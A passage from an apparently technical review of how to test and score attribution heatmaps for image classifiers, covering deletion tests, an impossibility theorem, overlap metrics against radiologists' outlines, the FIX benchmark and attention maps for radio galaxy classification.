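The usual deletion test, pixel flipping, removes the highest-scoring pixels first and records how quickly the classifier's output or accuracy falls. If the map is faithful, this should lower the output or accuracy faster than removing pixels in random order. The deletion test measures comprehensiveness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, and keeping only the highlighted pixels measures sufficiency.

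Removing pixels poses the same problem as it does for Shapley values, because something has to replace them. A galaxy with a black rectangle over its central bar doesn't look like any galaxy in the training set. If the classifier's output falls, the cause may be the missing bar or the rectangle's sharp edges. Researchers can check by deleting regions of the same size elsewhere in the galaxy and by trying several kinds of filling, including one that smoothly continues the surrounding starlight.

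Wilming and colleagues object that deletion tests give high scores to maps that highlight suppressors. In the background example, suppose that d averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10. Setting x₂ to zero makes the classifier output s + d instead of s, a mean squared error of 100. Setting x₁ to zero gives an error of 101. The test therefore rates x₂, which carries no class information, as almost as important as x₁. This is correct as a measure of reliance, since the classifier would do badly without either input. But a good result on a deletion test can't confirm that the highlighted region is informative.

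Wilming and colleagues also point out that a deletion test is itself an explanation method. Occlusion scores regions by how much the output falls when they are removed, which is very close to what the test measures. A good result for occlusion therefore partly reflects this similarity. It is stronger evidence of faithfulness if the test fills the removed regions differently than occlusion does, or removes many regions together.

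Alkhatib and Lowry used the sufficiency test to decide how much of a map to keep. For each image in a set that the classifier was not trained on, they find the highest threshold at which the pixels above it are enough to preserve the predicted class. They then choose a single threshold low enough to work for a required share of images, say 90%, and apply it to new images. If the new images come from the same source, the pixels above the threshold will preserve the prediction about as often as required.

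This guarantee holds even for a useless map. If the scores were random, the threshold would have to be very low, and the explanation might cover almost the whole image. A better method therefore meets the guarantee with smaller regions. In tests with five methods on six sets of images, FastSHAP, which trains a second network to estimate Shapley values, gave the best combination of small regions and preserved predictions. Keeping connected patches worked better than keeping scattered pixels.

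A sufficient region isn't necessarily the only one that the classifier uses. In the toy example, either end of the bar is enough to keep the output at 1, so a map that showed only one end would pass. Similarly, if a classifier could recognise the class from either a bar or an artefact, a map of the bar alone would be sufficient and would agree perfectly with the specialists, but it would omit the artefact.

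### Data with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct attribution map for a real image, so some researchers create data for which the correct map is known. A climate scientist could generate artificial maps of sea-surface temperature and define the output as a sum of known functions, one for the temperature at each grid point. The scientist could then train a network to predict that output and compare its heatmaps with the true contribution of each point. This works only if the network has learned the function well, because a faithful heatmap of a poorly trained network would reflect the network's mistakes and appear wrong. Explanation methods also tend to disagree when points interact, as with the cap in the toy example, and a simple sum leaves out those interactions.

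*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* tested attribution methods on artificial data whose informative inputs and suppressors were known. SHAP, LRP, LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles one input between examples and measures the loss of accuracy, all failed to reject the suppressors. The benchmark counts any score for a suppressor as an error, so it measures how well the methods find inputs that carry class information, not whether they identify the inputs the model relies on.

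Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, go further and question whether the maps mainly show what a network has learned. They trained convolutional networks on each of three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark covered the same part of the picture in 80% of the dog images but only 20% of the cat images, so it helped to predict the class. In the second, the watermark appeared in half the images of each class, and in the third, it appeared in none.

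The networks trained with the informative watermark used it. Their AUC for telling dogs from cats was 0.92 on test images watermarked in the same way, but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Networks trained on images with the balanced watermark scored between 0.886 and 0.892 on all three kinds of test images.

The team then gave every network the same test pictures with and without the watermark and computed maps with five methods: integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, two versions of LRP, and deconvolution, a forerunner of guided backpropagation. They divided the average score in the watermark area by the average over the whole picture. This ratio was around 1 for pictures without the watermark and around 2 for pictures with it, whether or not the network had learned to use the watermark.

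Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio. Whether the watermark was informative or balanced during training explained at most 3%. The ratio was slightly higher for networks that had learned the shortcut, but it was highest for networks trained without watermarks. An edge filter, which doesn't use the network at all, also responded strongly to the watermark.

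This is a serious problem for anyone who uses such maps to find shortcuts. Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to discover the watermark in the horse pictures, and Clark and colleagues used the same settings for one of their versions. The original finding still stands, because removing and adding the watermark changed the horse classifier's answers. But the 2026 results suggest that the heatmap might have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not relied on it. A heatmap might also highlight a galaxy's bar for the same reason, since the bar is bright and has fairly sharp edges.

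Some of these scores may have been faithful. The networks that had never seen a watermark had an AUC of 0.90 on clean pictures but 0.85 on the version where most dogs carried one. The watermark therefore affected their outputs, apparently by making dogs harder to recognize, and a faithful map should give it some weight. The stronger evidence against the maps is that they differed very little between the informative and balanced versions, even though the networks had learned very different things.

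The team also ignored the signs of the scores. In the randomisation tests, the signs of integrated gradients changed as soon as the weights did, while their sizes hardly changed, so signed maps might have separated the networks better. The team did not test plain gradients, Grad-CAM or occlusion. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they used one type of network and default settings, and that the differences between versions were statistically significant, so learning had some influence. They found a similar pattern when they brightened or darkened whole pictures instead of adding a watermark, except with deconvolution.

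They then reversed how brightness was stored, so that high numbers meant dark pixels. The pictures looked the same and the retrained networks did equally well, but the watermark now received less attribution with SHAP and one version of LRP, and for most networks with integrated gradients. For example, a bright pixel with a stored value of 0.9, a weight of w and a baseline of zero scores 0.9w. After the reversal its value is 0.1, the equivalent classifier has a weight of −w, and the score is −0.1w. The baseline is still zero, but zero now means white, so the method compares the pixel with white instead of black. Astronomers often display negatives, with dark stars on a white sky, and the maps for a network trained on those could be quite different from the maps for an equally good one trained on the originals.

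### What the impossibility theorem assumes

These tests cover particular methods on particular networks, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a large family of methods can't be relied on to work for every network. The simplest case has one input, with an image at x = 1 and a baseline at 0. A complete method must give the input a score of f(1) − f(0). Suppose one classifier's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 between those points, while another's rises to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. Both get a score of 1, but increasing the input slightly beyond x = 1 raises the first output and lowers the second. A third classifier whose output rises to 1 and falls back to 0 would get a score of zero, even though its output is changing steeply at x = 1.

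The theorem extends this to many inputs. A user looks at the score of one input and has to decide between two descriptions of how the output behaves when that input changes within a certain range. Specificity is the chance of accepting one description when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the other is true. Both refer to the least favourable classifier that fits the description. The theorem states that the two chances can't add up to more than 1, which a coin flip also achieves. It rests on these assumptions:

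- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the difference between the output for the image and the average output for the baseline.
- The method is linear in a particular sense. If the classifier is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score that it would get from its own function alone.
- The input can vary continuously, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
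- The possible classifiers include every function that behaves in the described way within that range and consists of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.
- The user has only the scores to go on and knows nothing more about the classifier or its training.

Integrated gradients and SHAP are complete and linear, so the theorem covers both. Occlusion isn't complete, since its two scores for the toy bar add up to 0 although the output differs from the baseline by 1. The plain gradient isn't complete either, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always correctly detects whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. They also note that nearly any method works if the classifier is linear.

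Because of the assumption about the baseline, the theorem doesn't rule out every use of integrated gradients and SHAP. It doesn't apply when a user wants to know what happens if an input is replaced by the baseline, since the range in question then includes the baseline. With only one input, a complete method answers that question exactly, but with several it may not. In the toy bar, for example, each end gets 0.5 although replacing either one changes nothing.

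The theorem concerns the worst possible classifier, and training may produce better-behaved ones. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't exclude this, so they trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of small images, and took 20 test examples from each dataset. They used the attributions to judge whether increasing a single feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature, for changes of up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

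In these experiments, each image feature was a single pixel. Specialists outline regions of many pixels, and errors in the individual scores might partly average out over a region. The theorem also applies to groups of features, so this averaging is not guaranteed, but the experiments don't show how badly the methods do on regions the size of a galaxy's bar.

A map of one network also may not apply to others trained on the same data. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, one network may rely mostly on the first and an equally accurate one on the second. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful to each network, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. That figure needs some caution because the paper also misstates a theorem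 by Bilodeau and colleagues, saying it proves that completeness and linearity can't coexist, when SHAP has both. The basic point is still sound, so an astronomer who retrains a galaxy classifier should compute the maps again, and a claim about a whole type of classifier needs maps from several training runs.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of changing the input and running the classifier again. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to tell whether a classifier is sensitive to ten pixels under a watermark. This test would never flag an insensitive classifier and would detect at least 90% of sensitive ones, provided that the output can't change faster than a known rate. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody could test every possible change to a galaxy's bar this way. Researchers can instead choose a few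 changes that would matter to a specialist, such as fading the bar into the surrounding disc, and record what happens to the output. A heatmap can help them decide which regions to change first.

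## Measuring agreement between a map and an expert's region

A heatmap gives every pixel a score, while an expert's outline only separates marked pixels from unmarked ones. Researchers can compare the two in several ways, which often give different results for the same heatmap and outline. An agreement score of 0.33 may be far above chance for a small region but no better than chance for a large one.

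### Four ways to score a match

Let E be the set of pixels that an expert marked in an image of N pixels. To compute intersection over union (IoU), researchers choose a threshold and keep the set M of pixels whose map scores lie above it. They then divide the number of pixels in both sets by the number in at least one:

IoU = |M ∩ E| / |M ∪ E|

Suppose an astronomer marks the 1,000 pixels that make up the bar in an image of a galaxy, and researchers select the 1,000 pixels with the highest values in the map. If 500 pixels are in both sets, the two sets together contain 1,500 different pixels, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 500/1,500, or about 0.33.

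The bar fills a tenth of the image, so 1,000 pixels scattered at random would put about 100 on the bar. That gives 100/1,900, or about 0.05. This is the uniform-chance baseline. If the expert's region fills a fraction p of the image and the kept part of the map fills a fraction q, the baseline is roughly:

pq / (p + q − pq)

A score of 0.33 is about six times the chance baseline here, but it would equal that baseline if the region and the kept pixels each filled half the image.

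The top pixels of a heatmap usually form blobs, which makes a chance match much more likely. If the pixels were scattered, an overlap of 500 pixels would practically never happen by chance. But if the expert's region were a square in the centre and the top pixels formed a square of the same size, placed at random within the frame, the second square would cover at least half of the first about 13% of the time. A match on one image is therefore weak evidence. For galaxies, the baseline should also allow for a bright central source.

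The pointing game uses only the map's peak. An image counts as a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the expert's region:

hit rate = number of hits / number of images

The hit rate is the fraction of maps whose highest-valued pixel falls inside the expert's region. It needs no threshold. A random pixel would score a hit with probability p, the fraction of the image that the region covers, so the baseline is 0.1 for a bar that covers a tenth of the image. The hit rate ignores the rest of the map, so a map that peaks on the bar counts as a hit even if it also highlights half the background.

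A third score is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the region. Researchers usually set negative scores to zero first:

share = Σ aⱼ over pixels in E / Σ aⱼ over all pixels

A uniform map has a share of p. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) divides the share by p and calls the result enrichment. A uniform map then scores 1 whatever the region's size. However, the highest possible score is 1/p, so small regions can score much higher than large ones.

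Rank correlation compares the order of the pixels in two maps. If rⱼ is pixel j's rank in the heatmap and sⱼ is its rank in the expert's map, then:

ρ = Σ (rⱼ − r̄)(sⱼ − s̄) / √[Σ (rⱼ − r̄)² × Σ (sⱼ − s̄)²]

Here r̄ and s̄ are the average ranks. The score is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. It suits a graded record, such as a map of where a radiologist looked. In an outline, all the marked pixels tie, and so do all the unmarked ones. These ties lower the highest possible score to √(3p(1 − p)) if the heatmap has no ties, where p is the fraction of pixels marked. Even a heatmap that ranked every pixel of the bar above every other pixel would score only 0.52.

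The table gives chance values and limits for regions of three sizes. The IoU row assumes that researchers keep as many pixels as the expert marked.

| | Region fills 1% of image | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU by chance | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Hit rate by chance | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Share of attribution by chance | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Highest possible enrichment | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| Rank correlation by chance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
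| Highest possible rank correlation with an outline | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.87 |

### What the threshold does

IoU is the only one of the four scores that needs a threshold, and raising or lowering the threshold can reduce the score even when the map stays the same. In the galaxy example, if the researchers keep 4,000 pixels instead of 1,000 and these include the whole 1,000-pixel bar, IoU falls to 1,000/4,000, or 0.25. If they keep only the top 250 pixels and all of these are on the bar, IoU is 250/1,000, which is also 0.25.

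Qiu (2026) measured this effect in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, using 984 boxes that radiologists had drawn around abnormalities in ChestX-ray14, a large public collection of chest X-rays. Qiu put a box around the part of each heatmap above the threshold and compared it with the radiologist's box. One set of heatmaps came from class activation mapping, a forerunner of Grad-CAM that combines a network's last feature grids using the classifier's weights.

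With the threshold halfway up each map's range, the typical box was 5.9 times as large as the radiologist's. A box that size can't have an IoU above 1/5.9, or 0.17, however well centred it is. Raising the threshold to 70% of the range shrank the typical box to 2.1 times the radiologist's. The proportion of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1 rose from 53% to 59%, but the proportion with at least 0.5 fell from 14% to 7%. A researcher could therefore defend either threshold by choosing which result to report.

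Some researchers use the experts' outlines to set the threshold. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which introduces a network that classifies a radiograph patch by patch, tuned a separate threshold for each abnormality to maximize average IoU on a validation set. The test images were separate, so this is a reasonable way to compare methods, but the tuning also supplies information about each abnormality's usual size. Any baseline map should get the same tuning, or its score will be unfairly low.

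The score also depends on which area the overlap is divided by. Qiu also reports the overlap divided by the area of the heatmap's box. This favors small boxes, because a small box inside the expert's region scores 1 even if it misses most of the region. *A Comparison of Object Detection and Phrase Grounding Models* (2025) used a similar score to compare predicted boxes with radiologists' gaze. In one example, the predicted box lay entirely within the area the radiologist had looked at, so it scored 1, but its IoU with the box around the abnormality was about 0.27.

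### Heatmaps and radiologists on the same radiographs

Experts' outlines differ, so a heatmap's score needs to be compared with a human's. In 2022, Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and colleagues published a benchmark that makes this comparison for seven widely used saliency methods on ten kinds of finding in chest radiographs. The heatmaps located the findings less accurately than radiologists did, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*.

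The team released its outlines as a dataset called CheXlocalize. The images come from inpatients and outpatients at Stanford Hospital. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) lists the ten findings as atelectasis, enlarged heart, consolidation, oedema, enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widening of the central part of the chest), lung lesion, lung opacity, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), pneumothorax (air around the lung) and support devices such as tubes. The validation set has 234 radiographs from 200 patients, and the test set has 668 radiographs from 500 patients.

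Two radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, drew the reference outlines. Three others, with 9 to 18 years of experience, marked the test images separately under the same instructions. These three also marked the single most representative point of each finding, so researchers could score both people and heatmaps on the pointing game. The three radiologists' score measures how often independent specialists agree about location.

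Chapagai and colleagues repeated this comparison with two new networks trained on ChestX-ray14. On 520 findings from the Stanford test set, the radiologists' points fell inside the reference outline 88.8% of the time. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside it 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and 38.1% of the time for a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

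These networks came from a different hospital, which may have widened the gap. A heatmap can also miss the expert's region because the network missed the finding. DenseNet's hit rate was 54.1% on all 827 outlined findings, but 68.7% on those it had correctly reported as present. The transformer's hit rate fell from 36.8% to 15.1% under the same restriction. Grad-CAM may not suit the transformer, since its maps had little in common with those from LIME and SHAP, which agreed fairly well with each other.

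Results varied widely by type of finding. DenseNet's peak fell inside the radiologist's box for 96.4% of the enlarged hearts in ChestX-ray14, but for only 5.3% of the pleural thickening cases at two hospitals in Hanoi. Size probably explains part of this gap, since an enlarged heart fills much of the middle of the image, while pleural thickening can be a narrow strip along the edge of the lung. The hospitals also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

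Qiu separated the effect of location from that of size by comparing each heatmap box with control boxes of the same dimensions, which were shifted, placed at random or fixed at the centre of the image. A box counted as correct if at least a tenth of its area lay inside the radiologist's box. For each finding, the heatmap boxes had to do better than the best control.

By this standard, a control box was correct for every enlarged heart in ChestX-ray14, so class activation mapping could not do better than the control on that finding. Nodules are much smaller, and Grad-CAM's boxes were correct for only 13% of them. Yet across three training runs, only the Grad-CAM box was correct for 7 to 10 nodules, and there were none for which only the control box was correct. The low score for nodules was therefore better evidence of localisation than a perfect score for enlarged hearts.

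On CheXlocalize, averaged over findings, Grad-CAM's boxes were correct 59.8% of the time and class activation mapping's 65.3%, compared with 60.6% for the controls. Each method reliably outperformed its controls on only two of eight findings. The test is demanding because it uses the best control for each finding, but the radiologists' own boxes still outperformed their controls on four to seven of the seven or eight findings that Qiu could test.

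The radiologists' result depended on which group's outlines Qiu used as the reference. When Qiu used IoU with the two-person group's outlines as the reference, the three-person group beat its controls on seven of eight findings. With the roles reversed, the two-person group beat its controls on four of eight. The three-person group had drawn tighter outlines, typically 68% as large as the other group's. Even under identical instructions, specialists can agree on where a finding is but disagree on how much of the image to include.

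*Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) compares DenseNet-121, trained on the collection from which CheXlocalize comes, with two variants, "in-mask" and "out-mask". All three recognised atelectasis about equally well, with AUCs of 0.83 or 0.84, but their Grad-CAM hit rates were 0.11 for the plain network, 0.58 for the in-mask version and 0.03 for the out-mask version. The explanation method was the same throughout, so a hit rate depends on the network as well as the method. This makes it hard to know what a low score reflects, and methods ranked by their scores on one network may rank differently on another.

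A map made without the classifier can still score well. Qiu made one, also without disease labels, by measuring how unusual each patch of a radiograph was compared with patches at the same position in 1,000 others. On ChestX-ray14, 50.4% of its boxes had an IoU of at least 0.1 with the radiologist's box, averaged over findings. Class activation mapping reached 48.4% and Grad-CAM 53.3%.

Qiu then multiplied the classifier-free map by the class activation map. At equal box sizes, the resulting map matched the radiologists' boxes better than class activation mapping or Grad-CAM did, but it was the least faithful of the three in an occlusion test. The gain in overlap is somewhat uncertain because Qiu used the same boxes to design the method and to score it.

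Agreement scores might still be useful to radiologists if low scores exposed wrong answers. Chapagai and colleagues tested this with enrichment, using a region that covered the lungs and heart. Among cases where the network reported a finding, they measured how often a correct report had higher enrichment than a wrong one. Chance would give 50%. For DenseNet, the figure was 48% on ChestX-ray14, 49% at Stanford and 62% in Hanoi, compared with 61% to 69% when they used the network's own confidence instead of enrichment.

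Adding enrichment to a confidence-based detector never raised its AUC by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the DenseNet detector worse. However, the region was very coarse. A heatmap could lie entirely inside the chest and still be on the wrong lung, so a score based on the expected site of each disease might do better.

### FIX and FIXScore

Drawing outlines takes a lot of expert time, and some criteria have no fixed outline. In *The FIX Benchmark* (Features Interpretable to eXperts), Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024) worked with specialists to develop a score that can use either outlines or rules. The benchmark has six tasks in cosmology, medicine and psychology. T-FIX is the version for text explanations.

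FIXScore doesn't grade a heatmap directly. It grades a set of groups, where each group is a set of pixels, time steps or words that a method has put together. A function called ExpertAlign gives each group a value from 0 to 1 for how well it matches the experts' criterion. Each pixel i then gets the average value of the groups that contain it, or 0 if no group does:

FeatureAlign(i) = average of ExpertAlign(g) over all groups g that contain i

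FIXScore is the average over all d pixels:

FIXScore = (1/d) Σᵢ FeatureAlign(i)

With explicit criteria, experts' regions are available, and ExpertAlign is the group's best IoU with any of them:

ExpertAlign(g) = max over regions E of |g ∩ E| / |g ∪ E|

FIXScore averages over all pixels, including those outside the expert's regions. When the regions leave much of the image uncovered, a method that finds them exactly can score no higher than one that returns the whole image. If the bar is the only region in the galaxy image, a method that returns exactly the bar gets 1 for each of the bar's 1,000 pixels and 0 for the other 9,000, so its FIXScore is 0.1. A method that returns the whole image as one group has an IoU of 0.1 with the bar, and every pixel gets that value, so it also scores 0.1. If the astronomer marks the remaining 9,000 pixels as a second region, a method that returns both regions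 exactly scores 1, but one that returns the whole image scores 0.9.

Two of the tasks use explicit criteria. In one, surgeons outlined organs in images from gallbladder operations. In the other, a pretrained network outlined 14 anatomical structures, such as the heart and the left collarbone, in chest radiographs. These outlines mark structures that radiologists refer to in reports, so they don't show where the disease is.

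With implicit criteria, experts specify a formula that scores any group without an annotated region. The cosmology task uses simulated mass maps, which show how matter is distributed across part of the sky. A network has to estimate two numbers from each map: Ωₘ, which describes the average density of matter, and σ₈, which describes how unevenly it is spread. Cosmologists look at clusters, which are dense and appear as bright dots, and voids, which are large, dark and sparse. The score for a group is:

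ExpertAlign(g) = purity × ratio

The ratio is the proportion of the group's pixels that are in a void or a cluster. Purity is 1 if those pixels are all in voids or all in clusters, and lower if they are mixed. If 80% of a group's pixels are in voids and the rest are in neither structure, its score is purity times ratio, or 1 × 0.8 = 0.8.

In the supernova task, a classifier sorts simulated light curves into 14 kinds of astronomical object. A light curve records an object's brightness over time, here through several colour filters. A group is a set of time steps, and its score is:

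ExpertAlign(g) = max over filters of p × d

In this formula, p is the proportion of measurements that follow a straight line, and d is the proportion of time steps that have a measurement. If 90% of the points in the best filter fit a line but only half the time steps have data, the group scores 0.45.

This rule identifies stretches that an astronomer could describe easily, but those stretches may not distinguish one class from another. A steady stretch before the explosion might score well even though many kinds of object look steady for a while, and the curved peak might score badly even though its shape could help identify a supernova. A good FIXScore on this task is therefore weaker evidence about expert criteria than a match with a region astronomers had marked for a particular class.

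Jin and colleagues report these average scores, rounded here to three decimal places:

| Method | Gallbladder surgery | Chest radiographs | Mass maps | Supernovae |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input as one group | 0.465 | 0.215 | 0.548 | 0.015 |
| Random groups | 0.108 | 0.043 | 0.551 | 0.036 |
| Equal patches or time slices (best size) | 0.033 | 0.100 | 0.556 | 0.056 |
| Quickshift | 0.266 | 0.342 | 0.549 | – |
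| Watershed | 0.281 | 0.145 | 0.559 | – |
| Segment Anything | 0.364 | 0.315 | 0.552 | – |
| CRAFT | 0.028 | 0.118 | 0.400 | – |
| Clustering | 0.284 | 0.263 | 0.552 | 0.262 |
| Archipelago | 0.327 | 0.215 | 0.554 | 0.257 |

Quickshift joins similar neighbouring pixels, and Watershed divides an image as if flooding a landscape. Segment Anything is a large general-purpose network for outlining objects. CRAFT maps the visual concepts a network has learned. The clustering method merges segments with similar features. The team also adapted Archipelago, an existing explanation method.

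Jin and colleagues conclude that popular methods align poorly with expert knowledge. The surgery results support this strongly, since no method did as well as treating the whole image as one group. On mass maps, every method except CRAFT scored between 0.549 and 0.559, while random groups scored 0.551. These scores are too close to show whether one of these methods found voids and clusters better than another. On supernovae, clustering and Archipelago scored about seven times as high as random groups, so their score of 0.26 is a real improvement even though it looks low.

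The table has no score for an expert, so it is hard to say how low these scores are. With explicit criteria, a perfect set of groups scores 1 only if the experts' regions cover the whole image, and Jin and colleagues note that voids and clusters don't cover a whole mass map. Different tasks also use different versions of ExpertAlign, so 0.55 on mass maps can't be read as better than 0.26 on supernovae.

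Most of the methods in the table don't use a classifier trained for the task. Quickshift and Watershed, for example, divide a radiograph the same way whatever disease a network is trained to detect. A low FIXScore therefore means that a method's groups are poorly suited to building an explanation that experts could follow.

### Classifying from the highlighted segments

*Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, by Müller, Thoß and colleagues, points out at least three possible reasons why a heatmap and an expert's region differ. The network may use unsuitable parts of the image, the heatmap may misrepresent what the network uses, or the expert may be wrong about which parts matter. Measuring the overlap more precisely can't distinguish between these reasons.

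Researchers can extend the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests to people instead of measuring overlap. People and the network classify the same pictures, with either only the highlighted segments visible or only those segments hidden. The people's answers show whether the segments contain information that people can use.

Hiding the rest of the image is important because people who can see the whole picture can ignore the heatmap. Müller and colleagues cite two studies in which people saw the full image with a heatmap. The heatmaps did not help them classify the image, and it made no difference whether the highlighted areas were relevant.

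Their own experiments used four kinds of segment from photographs of objects, indoor scenes and landscapes. Two kinds came from people, one based on their eye movements and the other on the areas they selected by hand as most relevant. The other two came from applying the attribution methods Grad-CAM and XRAI to a ResNet, a widely used convolutional network. XRAI scores connected regions instead of separate pixels. In two experiments, participants classified the segments while the researchers recorded their errors and reaction times. In a third, participants rated the segments and the network classified them.

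Participants found Grad-CAM's segments easy to classify for indoor scenes and landscapes but not for objects. The opposite was true of XRAI's segments. The network's performance on these segments largely followed the same pattern, but people and the network performed differently on the segments that came from eye movements and manual selection. A region that is enough for a person may therefore not be enough for a network, so a heatmap that matched such a region perfectly could leave out something the network needs.

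Earlier results were mixed. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2019), one group of people ranked 50 segments of each scene by relevance. A second group then saw the segments one at a time, ordered either by that ranking or by a network's attributions, and recognised the scene from fewer segments with the network's order. The first group had put the main object first and neglected its surroundings, which help viewers recognise a scene.

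Rong and colleagues (2021) tracked the eye movements of people distinguishing between very similar bird species. A network needed less of the image to classify it well when the segments came from those eye movements than when they came from attribution methods. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because they used different pictures, obtained the human segments differently, and differed in whether people or a network did the classifying.

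For the galaxy classifier, researchers could show astronomers and the network only the pixels that a heatmap highlights. If both still recognised a bar, those pixels would contain enough information for both. If only the network did, it might be using something that astronomers don't notice or don't consider relevant. If only the astronomers did, the heatmap might have left out part of what the network uses, or the blank surroundings might have caused the network to misclassify the image.

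The shape of the visible segment could also reveal the answer. A long, narrow opening across the middle of a galaxy suggests a bar even if it shows only smooth starlight. Researchers can check for this by placing openings of the same shape over unbarred galaxies and counting how often the astronomers and the network report a bar.

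## Agreement by coincidence

A heatmap and an expert's outline can overlap simply because both follow something else in the image, such as brightness. This is a particular risk in astronomy, where most of a typical image is dark sky and almost everything of interest is bright. Radio galaxies make a good test case because astronomers sort them by a short written rule, and several teams have compared their networks' heatmaps with the features that rule describes.

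### The Fanaroff-Riley classes

A radio galaxy has a black hole at its centre that drives jets of particles outwards, usually in two opposite directions. The jets glow at radio wavelengths and often end in wide clouds called lobes. In *The morphology of extragalactic radio sources of high and low luminosity* (1974), Bernard Fanaroff and Julia Riley reported that the positions of a source's bright and faint regions are correlated with its luminosity. They had divided 57 sources into two classes using a ratio that Kembavi and Narlikar (1999), in *Fanaroff-Riley Classification*, define as follows:

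R = distance between the brightest regions on opposite sides of the galaxy / total extent of the source

If R is below 0.5, the source belongs to class FRI. These sources are edge-darkened, meaning they are brightest fairly close to the middle and fade outwards. If R is above 0.5, the source belongs to class FRII. These are edge-brightened, often with compact hot spots near the far ends of the lobes.

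*Types of Radio Sources* states the Fanaroff-Riley rule for emission outside the central feature, so a bright nucleus doesn't make a source an FRI. In *Revisiting the Fanaroff-Riley dichotomy and radio-galaxy morphology*, Mingo, Croston and colleagues (2019) wrote a program that applies the rule to each side of a source separately, and used it on 5,805 sources. The program checks whether the brightest region on a side is nearer to the host galaxy than that side's midpoint is. If the nucleus is the brightest structure, the program masks it and uses the remaining emission.

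The rule also depends on the faint outer edge, which determines the total extent. Suppose the two brightest regions are 40 pixels apart in a source 100 pixels long. R is 0.4, so the source is an FRI. If noise hid the last 20 pixels at each end, the source would seem 60 pixels long, R would be 0.67, and an astronomer would call it an FRII. Mingo and colleagues had to consider this when choosing their noise threshold, because a high threshold can make FRI sources with faint edges look too small.

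Some astronomers would replace the ratio. *The Fanaroff-Riley classification of southern extragalactic radio sources*, which covers 339 sources, concludes that moments of the brightness along a source's long axis describe edge-darkening better than the ratio does. Moments summarise how the light is spread over the whole length, so they use much more of the image than just its two brightest spots.

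### A network with attention gates

In *Attention-gating for improved radio galaxy classification* (2021), Bowles, Scaife and colleagues trained networks to separate FRI from FRII galaxies. They reported that the regions highlighted in the networks' attention maps "align well" with those an expert would look at.

Bowles and colleagues' main dataset was MiraBest, which Porter and Scaife (2023) describe in detail. The labels come from an earlier catalogue, whose makers classified each source by eye using the Fanaroff-Riley rule. Each image is 150 pixels square and centred on the radio galaxy. To remove noise, the MiraBest team set every pixel below a threshold to zero, then rescaled each image so that its brightest pixel was 255. Bowles and colleagues left out 34 hybrids, which look like an FRI on one side and an FRII on the other. They kept 153 of the remaining 1,222 sources (591 FRI and 631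 FRII) for testing.

An attention gate multiplies a convolutional network's features at each position by a weight before passing them on. If xᵢⱼ is the value of feature i at position j, and aⱼ is the weight there, the network adds up the weighted values over the whole image:

Fᵢ = Σⱼ aⱼxᵢⱼ

The attention map shows the weights aⱼ. To compute them, the gate combines the features at each position with coarser features from deeper in the network, reduces the result to a single number, and normalises these numbers across the image. The main network had three gates at different resolutions, which together produced 54 sums. It classified the galaxy from those sums alone, so no information could bypass the gates.

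Bowles and colleagues tried four ways of normalising the weights and four ways of combining the gates' outputs into an answer, a step they call aggregation. This gave 16 combinations. One aggregation method averages the gates' separate classifications, and another, called fine-tuned, trains a final layer to combine them. The table shows the accuracy of each normalisation with fine-tuned aggregation, and what the team saw in the maps after averaging them over many galaxies.

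| Normalisation | What it does to the weights | Accuracy | Average maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Stretches them so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1 | 84% | Central blob for FRI, ring for FRII |
| Standardisation | Subtracts 0.5 and divides by 0.25 | 66% | Centre highlighted in some models, empty space around the sources in others |
| Sigmoid | Squeezes each one separately into the range 0 to 1 | 87% | Empty space around the sources, with little difference between classes |
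| Softmax | Makes them positive, with a total of 1 | 87% | No helpful pattern |

The team chose range normalisation for their main network because its maps were easier to interpret. They also used three gates, although two gave slightly higher accuracy, because the maps from one or two gates were more diffuse.

### What the radio maps match

The researchers judged by eye that the maps match an expert's attention. They did not ask astronomers to mark the regions they used, and the paper reports no score for overlap between the maps and any expert annotation. It presents maps of individual galaxies and averages over each class.

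The two main examples are an FRI and an FRII that the team chose because their classes were clear. In both, the network gave more weight to the area around the source than to the source itself, so the source appears as a dark shape in the middle of the highlighted region. An astronomer applying the rule would look at the source's bright regions, which lie inside that dark shape.

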